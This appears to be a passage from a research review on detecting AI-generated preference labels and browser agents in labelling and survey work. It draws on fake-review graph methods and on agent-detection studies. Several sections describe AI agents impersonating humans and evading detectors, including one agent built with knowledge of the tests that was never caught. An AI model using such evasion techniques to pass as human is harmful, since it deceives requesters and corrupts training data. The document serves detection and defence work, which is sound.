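Fake-review detection features that depend on a person wanting to work fast still apply to preference labels, but most of those that depend on wanting to influence a rating do not. The requester can supplement the remaining features with records that review sites rarely make available to researchers.

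Time per item is the easiest of these signals to collect. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a labeller who submits a choice after eight seconds can't have read both in full. But this is only evidence of not reading, and someone clicking at random or an honest labeller who spotted a glaring error in the first line would produce the same record. Kaufmann and colleagues noted that people also tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. Labellers who use AI may not be fast at all, since pasting two answers into a chatbot and waiting for its reply takes time, and in one experiment AI suggestions did not make labellers faster. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports that response times become unreliable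 for telling people from bots when the people use AI.

Comparing a labeller's speed with their own past speed may be more useful than setting a fixed time limit. If someone who normally takes three minutes suddenly takes 40 seconds on equally long items, their reading speed is unlikely to be the reason. New instructions or easier items could explain the change, so the requester should check whether other labellers sped up by a similar amount in the same week.

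WU Vienna's laboratory guide, *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, recommends tracking pasting and looking for text that appears without matching keystrokes, but pasting is informative only where there is a text box. When labellers only choose between two answers, copying is more informative, because a labeller who uses a chatbot has to get both answers into it somehow. Ordinary reading is unlikely to involve copying the prompt and both answers in full, whereas someone who copies one sentence may just be looking up a fact.

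In a pilot on Prolific, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Many of the answers looked AI-written, and one explained that its author did not "experience confusion in the same way humans do". But the 45% counts attempts to copy or paste, not confirmed use of AI. Some chatbots can also read a screen directly, in which case there is nothing to copy. (A requester can block copying altogether, but that is prevention, and it removes the signal.)

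Window switching is an even weaker signal. A web page can record when the labeller leaves and returns, but not which website or application they used in between, and it can't detect a chatbot used on a phone. Nvidia's guidelines allow search engines, so a conscientious labeller who checks facts will leave the page more often than a careless one.

### Software that operates the browser

Mouse and keyboard records are much more useful for detecting AI-written labels when a browser agent does the labelling without a person. A browser agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read web pages, click and type. A labeller could start one on a queue of items and walk away. Rilla and colleagues call this full delegation. They use partial mediation for cases where a person takes part and uses a model for some of the work. The boundary is gradual, since many agents can hand control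 back to a person when they hit an obstacle.

Older bot detectors often mistake AI agents for humans. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate humans from bots, using data from simulated bots and from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. They tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled a browser for tasks such as filling in forms, logging in and scrolling. A simple neural network classed 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a more elaborate one 34.5% and a random forest 30.0%. The fourth classifier, XGBoost, caught every agent session, but Choudhary and colleagues consider this luck, because it relied on missing scroll and mouse events that it had learned to associate with simple bots.

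They then added agents to the training data as a separate class. Three types of classifier, each trained ten times, identified every agent session in the test data without mistaking a human or a bot for an agent. All the agents could also be identified with only two features, the number of mouse-movement events per second and the share of clicks that followed a sudden jump of the pointer. With this pair, 99.4% of the sessions classed as agents were agents.

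The improvement came from including agents in the training data. As Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, a two-class detector trained on agents labelled as bots would also have caught them, and a requester who only wants to know whether a person is doing the work doesn't need a third class.

The perfect scores also come from a narrow test. Choudhary and colleagues had expected to detect agents by their alternation between pauses for reasoning and bursts of action, but features designed to capture this pattern were unnecessary. The agents were detectable because they used Playwright, a common tool that lets programs control a browser and does not generate the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces. Making the pointer's path look human did not hide the agents, but the study did not cover agents that control the computer in other ways. The human and agent sessions also involved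 different tasks. Detection stayed perfect after the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the task, which reduces this concern, but people solving puzzles are still an odd comparison group for people reading long answers.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, gave humans, conventional web crawlers and six types of agent the same instructions on a website they controlled. They combined behaviour on the page with network data, such as the timing of requests and the way the browser set up its encrypted connection. A decision tree told the groups apart with 100% accuracy. The Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical network traffic but moved the mouse and pressed keys differently.

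It may even be possible to identify the model behind an agent from its actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script logged each click, scroll and keypress. They then used a classifier to predict which model had produced each log. F1 scores ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The highest score was for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of questions. For most models, F1 was above 70% on every set of tasks. The time between actions was the most useful information for the classifier.

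The model's name would be useful to a requester because it would show whose preferences had entered the data. But the classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance when agents used different connecting software from those in its training data. Training on both kinds of software brought the average F1 back to between 74% and 81%. Lugoloobi and colleagues also assume that the website already knows the visitor is an agent.

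When labellers write reasons, their typing rhythm is another source of evidence. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a writing platform whose detector uses keystroke timing and editing to estimate whether a person or a program is typing. In a test on essays of 1,000 to 2,000 characters, the detector caught 17 of 20 that an OpenAI agent had entered and flagged none of 17 that people had entered, with an AUC of 0.994. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same activity logs, caught 18 of the agent's essays but wrongly flagged one person's.

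Seventeen people are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 16% of honest writers would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 17. The detector also returns an inconclusive result when there is too little typing. An essay of 1,000 characters is about as long as one of Nvidia's longer reasons, but a ten-word explanation takes perhaps 60 keystrokes, and a choice without an explanation takes none.

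### The dispute over online surveys

The best evidence on whether paid workers use such agents comes from surveys. The debate began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it an invented age, education, income and home state. It remembered its earlier answers and simulated human reading times, mouse movements and typing.

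Westwood gave an AI survey respondent 20 attention checks (questions that catch people who aren't reading) 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

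The attention-check result is not very surprising, because those questions are designed to detect carelessness rather than the use of a language model. In preference labelling, a check that asks the labeller to choose the left-hand answer can catch someone who clicks at random, but an agent can pass it by following the instruction.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a survey panel undetected. Platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices, follow each participant's behaviour over time and look for unusual patterns across accounts. A fabricated person would have to build up a credible history there, and Westwood did not test whether one could. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't check the results. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's article, rejected the reply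 in May 2026. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another has advised the company.

Their objection is a good one against the fear that invented respondents will flood opinion polls. It reassures requesters less, because a labeller who delegates the work to software is still a real person with a genuine identity, a familiar device and perhaps years of history. Rothschild and colleagues treat this case, in which a human hands an agent a link, as separate and simpler, and they accept that Westwood demonstrated it.

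*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, tried to measure how often AI agents appear in online survey samples. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026), Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Mechanical Turk. The study's current abstract reports 13 samples from ten platforms and a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, the tool had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

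The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. The researchers therefore attribute most of the flagged responses to older scripted bots. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't given them access to the tool.

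An independent test appeared in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person, and on several kinds of agent. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them, and others because almost no agents did. Five worked well. The best used typing and flagged unusually fast or even rhythms, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. The others were a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and Google's reCAPTCHA. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, some of which appear here:

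| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with a person helping | 63.3% | 66.7% |

Prolific's 6% is not significantly different from the rate for people tested in person, so both studies broadly suggest that agents are rare there. Their results differ on Mechanical Turk, where Zhang and colleagues flagged more than twice the share that Prolific's tool did. One likely reason is that Prolific's main test looks for an automated browser, while a typing test can also catch a person who pastes in text from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues say such people may account for some of the failures on their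 test. If so, many of the flagged workers on Mechanical Turk were real people using AI, which is closer to what a requester should worry about. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all the agents whose designers did not know which tests to expect. One agent, built with full knowledge of the tests and repeated practice on the survey, was never caught, though it did not attempt reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

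Those economics protect a labelling project less well than they protect a survey. A survey participant sees each questionnaire once, whereas a labeller sees the same screen hundreds of times and can spread the effort of preparing an agent over all of them. Specialist labelling probably also pays much better per item. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that agents are rapidly becoming cheaper, and that their operators can learn from each published set of tests which behaviour to suppress.

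### Labellers who click for themselves

All these detectors look for software operating the browser. A labeller who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks the button themselves still produces human mouse movements, and typing out the chatbot's explanation produces human keystrokes. Zhu and colleagues say their platform can't rule out a writer copying AI text from another device, and Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use a language model to improve their own answers.

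A little human help can be enough for an agent to avoid detection. As the table shows, the five tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, but a third of the surveys that ChatGPT Atlas completed with a person's help passed all five (a flaw in the survey's design may have made this easier). NORC describes survey fraudsters who answer the opening questions by hand to get through screening and then switch to a bot. A requester who checks for agents only at log-in would miss them, so the software has to keep recording throughout the session.

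This gap is serious for preference labels because a labeller needs no technical skill to ask a chatbot and no effort to click the answer. Using an agent saves more work but leaves the clearest evidence. These methods may therefore catch only a small and unrepresentative share of the labellers who delegate, and a session without signs of automation is little evidence that a person made the choices.

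More intrusive recording would narrow the gap somewhat. The screen that de Langis and colleagues used, which blurs all text until the mouse passes over it, would reveal a labeller who never uncovered the second answer. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect keystroke timing to lose its value as agents learn to imitate it, and they favour physical evidence such as video and eye tracking. They also warn that every added check increases surveillance, and that the people most likely to refuse it include undocumented workers and political minorities. Losing them would harm a reward model meant to reflect many kinds of people. Even an eye tracker would show only that somebody had looked at both answers, and a labeller can do that and still submit the chatbot's choice.

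## Signals in networks of accounts and items

A labeller who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks the button leaves a session record that looks human. Network methods look at which accounts have judged which items and what those accounts have in common, rather than at single sessions. Akoglu and colleagues argue that this evidence is harder to fake than log-in times or IP addresses, because a fraudster sees only a small part of the network and can't tell what would look normal across the whole.

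Researchers treat the data as a graph, in which reviewers and products are points and each review is a line joining a reviewer to a product. Knowing whether the products a reviewer praised are any good helps in judging whether that reviewer is honest, but the evidence about the products comes from reviewers who may themselves be dishonest. An early method, from 2011, gave every reviewer, review and shop a score that depended on the other scores. It started with random scores and recalculated them until they settled. According to Akoglu and colleagues, the scores were not guaranteed to settle, and the method could not use text or behaviour as extra evidence.

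### FraudEagle, step by step

Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos (2013), in *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects*, introduced FraudEagle, which needs no confirmed examples of fraud. It reduces each rating to positive or negative and supposes that every reviewer is either honest or a fraudster and every product either good or bad. As *FairJudge* (2017) summarises the main assumption, fraudsters rate good products badly and bad products well, and honest users do the opposite. The following rates are illustrative:

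| Chance that a review is positive | Good product | Bad product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest reviewer | 90% | 10% |
| Fraudster | 20% | 80% |

The 20% allows for camouflage, meaning truthful reviews that a fraudster posts as cover.

The method is a form of belief propagation. Each point starts with a belief about itself, here 50% for either possibility, and then sends its neighbours messages about what they are likely to be. The message from point $i$ to point $j$ is

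$$m_{i\to j}(x_j) \propto \sum_{x_i} \phi_i(x_i)\,\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\prod_{k\in N(i)\setminus j} m_{k\to i}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a possible state of $i$ (honest or fraudster, good or bad), $\phi_i$ is the starting belief for $i$, and $\psi_{ij}$ is the table's probability for the review that joins $i$ and $j$. The product covers the messages to $i$ from all its neighbours except $j$, so that $j$'s own message doesn't feed back to it. The sign $\propto$ means the software rescales the two values to add up to 1.

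Suppose a hotel has nine positive reviews and one negative one. Nothing is known about the reviewers, so each starts with a 50% probability of being a fraudster. Each positive review therefore sends the hotel a message of 55% "good", the average of 90% for an honest reviewer and 20% for a fraudster. Together, the nine positive reviews make the hotel 86% likely to be good, and this is the message passed back to the critic. A fraudster is much more likely than an honest person to give a good hotel a negative review, so the critic's probability of being a fraudster rises from 50% to 77%. For each of the other nine reviewers, it falls to 30%.

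In the next round the critic's messages change too. If the same person has praised a second hotel, that praise now counts against it, with a message of 64% "bad". After enough rounds, the software calculates each point's final belief from its starting belief and everything its neighbours have sent:

$$b_i(x_i) \propto \phi_i(x_i)\prod_{k\in N(i)} m_{k\to i}(x_i)$$

A reviewer's suspicion score is the final belief that they are a fraudster. Real review graphs contain loops, so messages can keep circulating and may never converge. The documentation in the Review Graph Mining Project's *An implementation of Fraud Eagle* therefore recommends capping the number of rounds.

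The method would go wrong in the hotel example if the hotel had bought its nine positive reviews. The calculation would be the same, so it would identify the only honest reviewer as the likely fraudster. FraudEagle can correct this only if the nine accounts that posted the bought reviews have lost credibility elsewhere in the network.

FraudEagle found automated accounts in a large database of app reviews, but nobody had a list of the true fraudsters to check its results against. According to *Social Fraud Detection Review* (2021), FraudEagle's developers instead removed the likely fraudsters and measured how much the products' ratings changed. That test shows that the suspects had influenced the ratings, but honest reviewers with unusual opinions would also influence them.

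SpEagle, published in 2015, adds text and behaviour to the same machinery. It makes each review a point of its own, between reviewer and product, and replaces the uninformative starting beliefs with scores based on features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *ColluEagle*, describe the calculation. For each feature $l$, the software finds the share $f_l$ of cases that look more suspicious than this one, and combines the $F$ features into

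$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{F}\sum_{l=1}^{F} f_l^2}$$

A review that is among the most suspicious 2% on one feature, the top 10% on a second and exactly in the middle on a third scores 0.71. SpEagle was much more accurate than FraudEagle. Features of individual reviews helped most, and features of products had almost no effect.

A later method needs only a few confirmed cases. Danilchenko, Segal and Vilenchik (2022), in *Opinion Spam Detection: A New Approach Using Machine Learning and Network-Based Algorithms*, linked any two Yelp users who had reviewed the same business. They trained a classifier on a small set of users of known status, used it to estimate how likely each linked pair was to be of the same kind, and then ran belief propagation over the links with the clearest estimates. On Yelp's Chicago data they reached an AUC of 0.754 with 2.5% of users labelled, while a graph neural network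 trained on 80% had reached 0.742. Adding the network raised the AUC by at least 10% over the classifier alone.

In this test, a "spammer" was anyone with at least one review that Yelp's filter had removed, so the earlier doubt about what the filter selects also applies.

### Dense blocks and camouflage

Another way to use the graph is to look for dense blocks, in which a set of accounts has reviewed nearly all of the same products. A seller of fake reviews controls a limited number of accounts and has to use them for many customers, so these blocks are hard to avoid. The accounts can try to look normal by also reviewing popular products. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detection method that these extra reviews do not weaken.

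FRAUDAR measures the density of a set $S$ of accounts and products as

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}$$

where the sum runs over the reviews inside the set, $|S|$ is the number of accounts and products in it, and $d_j$ is the total number of reviews that product $j$ has received. A review of a product with 10,000 reviews counts 44% as much as a review of one with 50, because popular products attract many reviewers for innocent reasons. The software starts with the entire graph, removes the account or product that contributes least, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then returns whichever of the intermediate sets was densest.

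Cover reviews go to products outside the fraudulent block. They add nothing to the block's sum and leave $d_j$ unchanged for the products inside, so the block's density stays the same however many cover reviews the fraudsters post. This result depends on the choice of weights. If FRAUDAR gave less weight to reviews from very active accounts instead of reviews of popular products, fraudsters could reduce the weight of their fake reviews by posting more reviews.

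Hooi and colleagues also prove that the set FRAUDAR returns is at least half as dense as the densest set in the graph. They used this to calculate how much fraud could escape detection in real data. To stay hidden on TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts promoting 100 products would have to post fewer than 100 reviews, which is less than 2% of the possible account-product pairs. This figure assumes that at least half of each product's reviews are fake, so it does not cover a hotel with 500 genuine reviews that buys 50 fake ones. Because the proof only concerns density, FRAUDAR may also return an innocent set if it is denser than the fraudulent one. Hooi and colleagues say that fraud much sparser than the densest normal blocks will probably escape.

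FRAUDAR was tested in simulations that added 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews. Its F1 score was above 0.95 once the fake users had each reviewed an average of about eight of the fraudulent products (4%), whether or not they also reviewed honest products as camouflage. In a search of 1.47 billion follower links on Twitter, FRAUDAR found a group of 4,031 accounts that had 68% of all possible follower links to a group of 4,313 accounts. People who did not know which accounts FRAUDAR had selected checked a sample by hand. They classed 57% of the followers as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar follower counts. That is good evidence of a real ring, though 43% of the sampled followers showed no visible sign of fraud.

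### Reviewer groups and the features that matter

Some methods look directly for groups of reviewers. The first, from 2012, searched for sets of reviewers who had several products in common and ranked these sets by how suspiciously their members behaved. The ranking was necessary because reviewers often share products by coincidence, especially popular ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that this search misses groups that attack a single product and groups whose members overlap only loosely.

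Their own method, ColluEagle, compares reviewers in pairs. If two people reviewed the same product $\Delta t$ days and $\Delta r$ stars apart, their similarity is

$$4\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta t|}{\sigma_1}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta r|}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the typical gaps in time and rating. Two identical ratings on the same day score 1. If the same ratings are one typical time gap apart, they score 0.32. Pairs above a threshold become neighbours in a new graph, and belief propagation then spreads suspicion among them. Wang, Hu and colleagues report significantly better results than with FraudEagle or SpEagle. *Uncovering Crowdsourced Manipulation of Online Reviews*, which also models the relationship between pairs of reviewers, reports an AUC of up to 0.96 for reviews that were manipulated through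 crowdsourcing sites.

A graph can also show which features are most useful for detecting spam. *NetSpam* (Shehnepoor, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) linked reviews that had similar values on a feature, such as rating deviation. A feature's weight is roughly the share of its links that join two known spam reviews. On about 608,000 Yelp reviews, the share of negative ratings had a weight of 0.0032, and rating deviation and burstiness had 0.0029 each. Exclamation marks and first-person pronouns had about 0.001, and similarity of wording at most 0.0003. The weights are tiny because the software was given labels for only 5% of the reviews. The gap between behavioural and textual features was not always this large. In one of three smaller samples, exclamation marks weighed as much as rating deviation.

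The known cases again came from Yelp's filter. The more important problem for a requester is that the top two features are unlikely to expose a labeller who delegates only to save time. Averaged over the datasets, rating deviation ranked first and the share of negative ratings second.

### When the requester assigns the items

Dense blocks and reviewer groups are informative because reviewers choose what to review. Paid labellers usually receive their items from a queue. Suppose that 1,000 labellers each get 100 items, drawn at random from 10,000. Each item then has ten labels on average, and two given labellers share

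$$\frac{100 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 1$$

item on average. About 36% of pairs share none.

The density of the graph linking labellers to items depends only on how the requester assigns the items. If 20 labellers delegate everything to a chatbot, they are connected to the items in the same way as any other 20. FRAUDAR always returns a set, but here the set would reflect chance in the assignment. Posting times are also poor evidence of collusion, because the queue largely determines when two people see the same item.

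Agreement within a pair is not measurable either. If 70% of honest labellers prefer the more popular answer on each item, two of them agree 58% of the time. Two who copy the same chatbot might agree every time, but one shared item is too few to distinguish 58% from 100%. Of the 499,500 pairs, about 1,600 share at least five items by chance. If a requester checked only these pairs and everyone were honest, about 100 would still agree on every item they shared and be wrongly accused. Comparing each labeller with everyone who saw the same items provides enough data, but it no longer uses the shape of the network.

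FraudEagle could still run on such data, with "answer A is better" and "answer B is better" in place of good and bad products, because each item has ten labels. But it assumes that cheaters favour the wrong answer. If a chatbot picks the more popular answer on 80% of items and people pick it on 70%, FraudEagle will tend to rate labellers who use the chatbot as more honest than those who do their own labelling. It is better suited to detecting saboteurs who often choose the worse answer.

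Assignment is not always random. Contractors may reserve medical questions for nurses or Polish prompts for Polish speakers, which creates dense blocks of honest people. Where labellers can skip items, their choices could reveal that several accounts all avoid prompts with images that they can't easily paste into a chatbot. No published study seems to have tested this.

### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena is closer to a review site. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. The site picks the models, but visitors decide whether and how often to vote. A supporter of one company has a reason to favour its model. The graph here links voters to models instead of single items. There are far fewer models than items, so each active voter's record on a model soon becomes long enough to judge.

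One defence is to check for duplicate votes, where an account keeps giving the same verdict on the same pair of models. This check is easy to run but catches only crude repetition. A second defence compares an account's votes with normal voting patterns. If ordinary voters prefer a certain model half the time, the probability that an account would prefer it in 20 out of 20 comparisons by chance is about one in a million. An account that favours the model in only 14 of 20 comparisons is much harder to flag as suspicious, since about 6% of honest voters would favour it at least that often.

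Vote filtering discards votes that are unlikely under the current ranking, including honest ones. If model A beats model B in 85% of honest votes and the filter drops every vote with a predicted probability below 20%, B will appear never to beat A. A rate limit caps the number of votes per account. At ten votes a day, 1,000 votes take one account 100 days or 100 accounts one day, so the limit mostly makes cheating harder and new accounts more valuable to cheaters.

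In 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences against vote manipulation. They concluded in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that combining measures, including rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users, makes manipulation substantially more expensive. Min, Pang and colleagues evaluated several defences the same year in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. They were less reassured and called for continued work on prevention.

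A requester can use the comparison with normal voting patterns to look for paid labellers who favour one company's model. If 20 models wrote the answers, a labeller who has made 100 comparisons has seen each model about ten times, even under random assignment. The test will detect a labeller who delegates to a chatbot only if the chatbot strongly favours particular models' answers.

### Shared devices, payment details and traded accounts

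In paid labelling, networks are more useful when they link accounts to devices, internet addresses and payment details instead of items, because the requester's assignment of items doesn't affect those links. Payment details are probably the strongest link, since a labeller can disguise an address but has to be able to collect the money.

Telephone companies have long used links between accounts to recognise returning fraudsters. Akoglu and colleagues describe fraudsters who opened new accounts under other names after their old ones were closed, but kept calling the same numbers, so a company could identify them by whom they called. A labelling platform could likewise recognise a banned worker who returns under a new name but uses the same laptop or bank account.

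Belief propagation also works here, with the simpler assumption that linked accounts tend to be of the same kind. Akoglu and colleagues report an application in accounting, where researchers used warning flags from existing rules as starting beliefs and spread them between accounts that did business with each other. Evidence from linked accounts strengthened some flags and outweighed others, and the system caught significantly more of the risky accounts at the same low false-alarm rate.

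Many links are innocent. A couple may share a computer, and hundreds of people may use the same university or office network. FRAUDAR's weighting would help if the requester applied it to addresses and devices, because an address shared by 500 accounts would then count less than a third as much as a device shared by two. But a couple sharing a computer would get the same weight as one person with two accounts, so somebody would have to look at the case.

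There is also a market in labeller accounts, which the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch has investigated. When an account is sold, its device, location and payment details may all change within a few days. A rented account is harder to spot, since the owner may still receive the money and pass a share to the renter. If one seller supplies many accounts, a cluster of them may share a device or payment route.

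None of these signals shows who chose the labels. A person might buy an account because the platform does not accept workers from their country, and then do careful work. That is still account fraud, and it matters to a requester who needs to know where labellers live or what qualifications they hold. Someone who registered honestly and works on their own laptop can let a chatbot make every choice without creating any suspicious links.

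Even so, finding linked accounts can help detect AI-written labels. If one person runs ten accounts, the requester can examine 1,000 labels together instead of ten sets of 100. At the rates assumed above, 100 AI-written labels typically raise the odds that the labeller cheated about thirteenfold. A thousand would leave almost no doubt, provided that the same person ran all ten accounts and used AI on each. Linking accounts also lets the requester avoid counting one person twice on the same item, but this benefit is smaller because, in the example with 1,000 labellers, that person would supply two of the labels on only about 45 of the 10,000 items.

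## Patterns in the choices and scores themselves

A labeller's choices may come from a chatbot even when the account and mouse records look normal, so a requester can also check the choices for machine-like patterns.

The nearest equivalent in fake-review research is rating deviation, which is a weak signal on single items. Over many items, though, a chatbot may still differ consistently from people, for example by choosing the longer answer a little more often.

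Li and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, call the search for such patterns judgment detection. The detector receives a group of $m$ judgments by one judge,

$$G = \{(c_1, j_1), (c_2, j_2), \dots, (c_m, j_m)\}$$

where $c_i$ is the item judged (for a preference label, a prompt and its two answers) and $j_i$ is the score or choice. It has to decide whether the judge was a person or a language model, without any written comment to go on. The whole group has to come from the same source, so the definition covers a labeller who delegates everything but not one who delegates half.

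### How J-Detector works

Li and colleagues built J-Detector for this task. It turns each judgment into a list of numbers, beginning with the score. For a preference label, the score is a single step on the scale.

The next features are measurements of the answers. Software counts words, paragraphs and bulleted lists, and calculates how varied the vocabulary is. It estimates readability with the Coleman-Liau index, which is based on word and sentence length. It also measures how deeply the grammar is nested and how often hedging words such as "may" and "possibly" occur. For a pair of answers, the detector uses the differences between their measurements.

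The last group of features comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. It reads the prompt and both answers, compares the answers on qualities such as correctness and complexity, and labels the pair on the same scale as the labeller. This label works much like a reference label, which a requester obtains from a language model to compare labellers with.

A score of +2 for the second answer is unremarkable on its own, but it becomes slight evidence of a machine if that answer is also twice as long, full of lists and preferred by Qwen, provided that machines favour such answers more than people do. J-Detector learns combinations like this with a classifier built from many decision trees. One tree might first check whether the preferred answer is much longer, and then whether Qwen prefers it too. Li and colleagues trained three standard versions (random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost) on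 judgments whose source they knew.

J-Detector then adds up evidence from all the judgments in the group, so a tendency too weak to notice in one label can show up over many. With groups of 16, removing the extra features that measure the answers lowered F1 by 5.3%, and removing Qwen's ratings as well lowered it by 12.3%.

### Results on four datasets

To test the method, Li and colleagues assembled JD-Bench. They took human judgments from four public datasets and had 20 language models judge the same kinds of item under similar instructions. Two of the datasets come from Nvidia. HelpSteer3 holds the preference labels described earlier. For its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American labellers rated single answers on five qualities. The third dataset consists of peer reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. For the fourth, ANTIQUE,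 crowdworkers judged how well passages answered a question.

These are J-Detector's results for groups of four judgments. The ranges cover the three versions of the classifier.

| Dataset | What the judge gives | AUC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings of one answer, each from 0 to 4 | 1.00 | 99.5–99.8% |
| NeurIPS | Five ratings of one paper | 1.00 | 97.0–98.7% |
| ANTIQUE | A relevance ranking of three passages | 0.91–0.93 | 82.6–85.4% |
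| HelpSteer3 | One preference from −3 to +3 | 0.73–0.77 | 68.1–74.0% |

HelpSteer3 is by far the closest of the four to the data that reward models usually train on, and it has the worst result. An AUC of about 0.75 would be hard to act on. If the suspicion scores of human and machine groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human groups would catch only about a quarter of the machine groups.

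Other methods did worse still. Li and colleagues adapted RoBERTa and Longformer, two neural networks normally used to classify text, to read the scores as text, with or without the answers. These reached an AUC of only about 0.64–0.66 on HelpSteer3. Asking a language model whether a person or a machine had made the judgments gave results close to guessing on HelpSteer3, even after another model had compiled a list of typical differences for it.

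On HelpSteer2, however, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 98.1%, and adding the text of the answers hardly helped. So most of the evidence there must lie in how the five ratings relate to one another, which a single preference can't show. In people's ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness but only 0.18 between helpfulness and complexity. A model that gave higher complexity scores to every answer it rated as helpful would therefore be easy to distinguish from people, and the J-Detector results do show the models' strongest bias in complexity.

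How Nvidia prepared the human data is a reason for caution about all the HelpSteer results. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer, and Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations before publishing one set of ratings per answer. HelpSteer3's published preferences are averages of three labels. If JD-Bench uses these published scores, as its description suggests, its "human" scores are closer to the combined judgment of a small group than to that of one labeller.

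Ties show how this could mislead a detector. Nvidia's labellers could not call two answers equally good, so a zero appears in the published preferences only when opposing labels average out. Li and colleagues' prompt, however, let the models give a zero for "about the same". J-Detector could therefore have learned from how often zeros occur and on which items, but none of that would apply to raw labels, where honest people never give a zero.

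The published fields listed on the page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* include no labeller identifier, so the human groups probably mix labels from different people. It is hard to say whether mixing and averaging labels makes the test too easy or too hard. Averaging removes individual oddities, which should make the human groups more uniform and easier to recognise. But a chatbot's labels may resemble the combined labels of a group more than those of any one member, which would make a single real labeller easier to tell apart from a chatbot than the benchmark suggests.

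### What makes a judge easier to detect

Li and colleagues summarise the influences on detectability in a formula:

$$\text{Det}(G) = 1 - \exp\left(-\beta\, m\, d\, \log S\, \Delta^2\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of judgments in the group, $d$ the number of qualities rated and $S$ the number of possible scores. $\Delta$ is the distance between the human and machine distributions of judgments, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The constant $\beta$ depends on the dataset and the model. Detectability is 0 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates.

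Their experiments support the direction of each effect. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9% for a single judgment to 85.0% for a group of 16. If every judgment gave independent evidence, the separation between human and machine groups, measured in standard deviations, would quadruple. Treating the two F1 scores as accuracies implies that it roughly tripled. Most labellers provide far more than 16 labels, so a requester could detect machine labels considerably more accurately than the table suggests, as long as further labels from the same person keep adding new evidence.

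With NeurIPS reviews, using one rating instead of all five reduced F1 from 97.2% to 72.3%. The formula treats each rating as a separate observation, so it overstates how much information correlated ratings add. When helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, the second rating can add little unless the two are related differently in the model's ratings than in people's.

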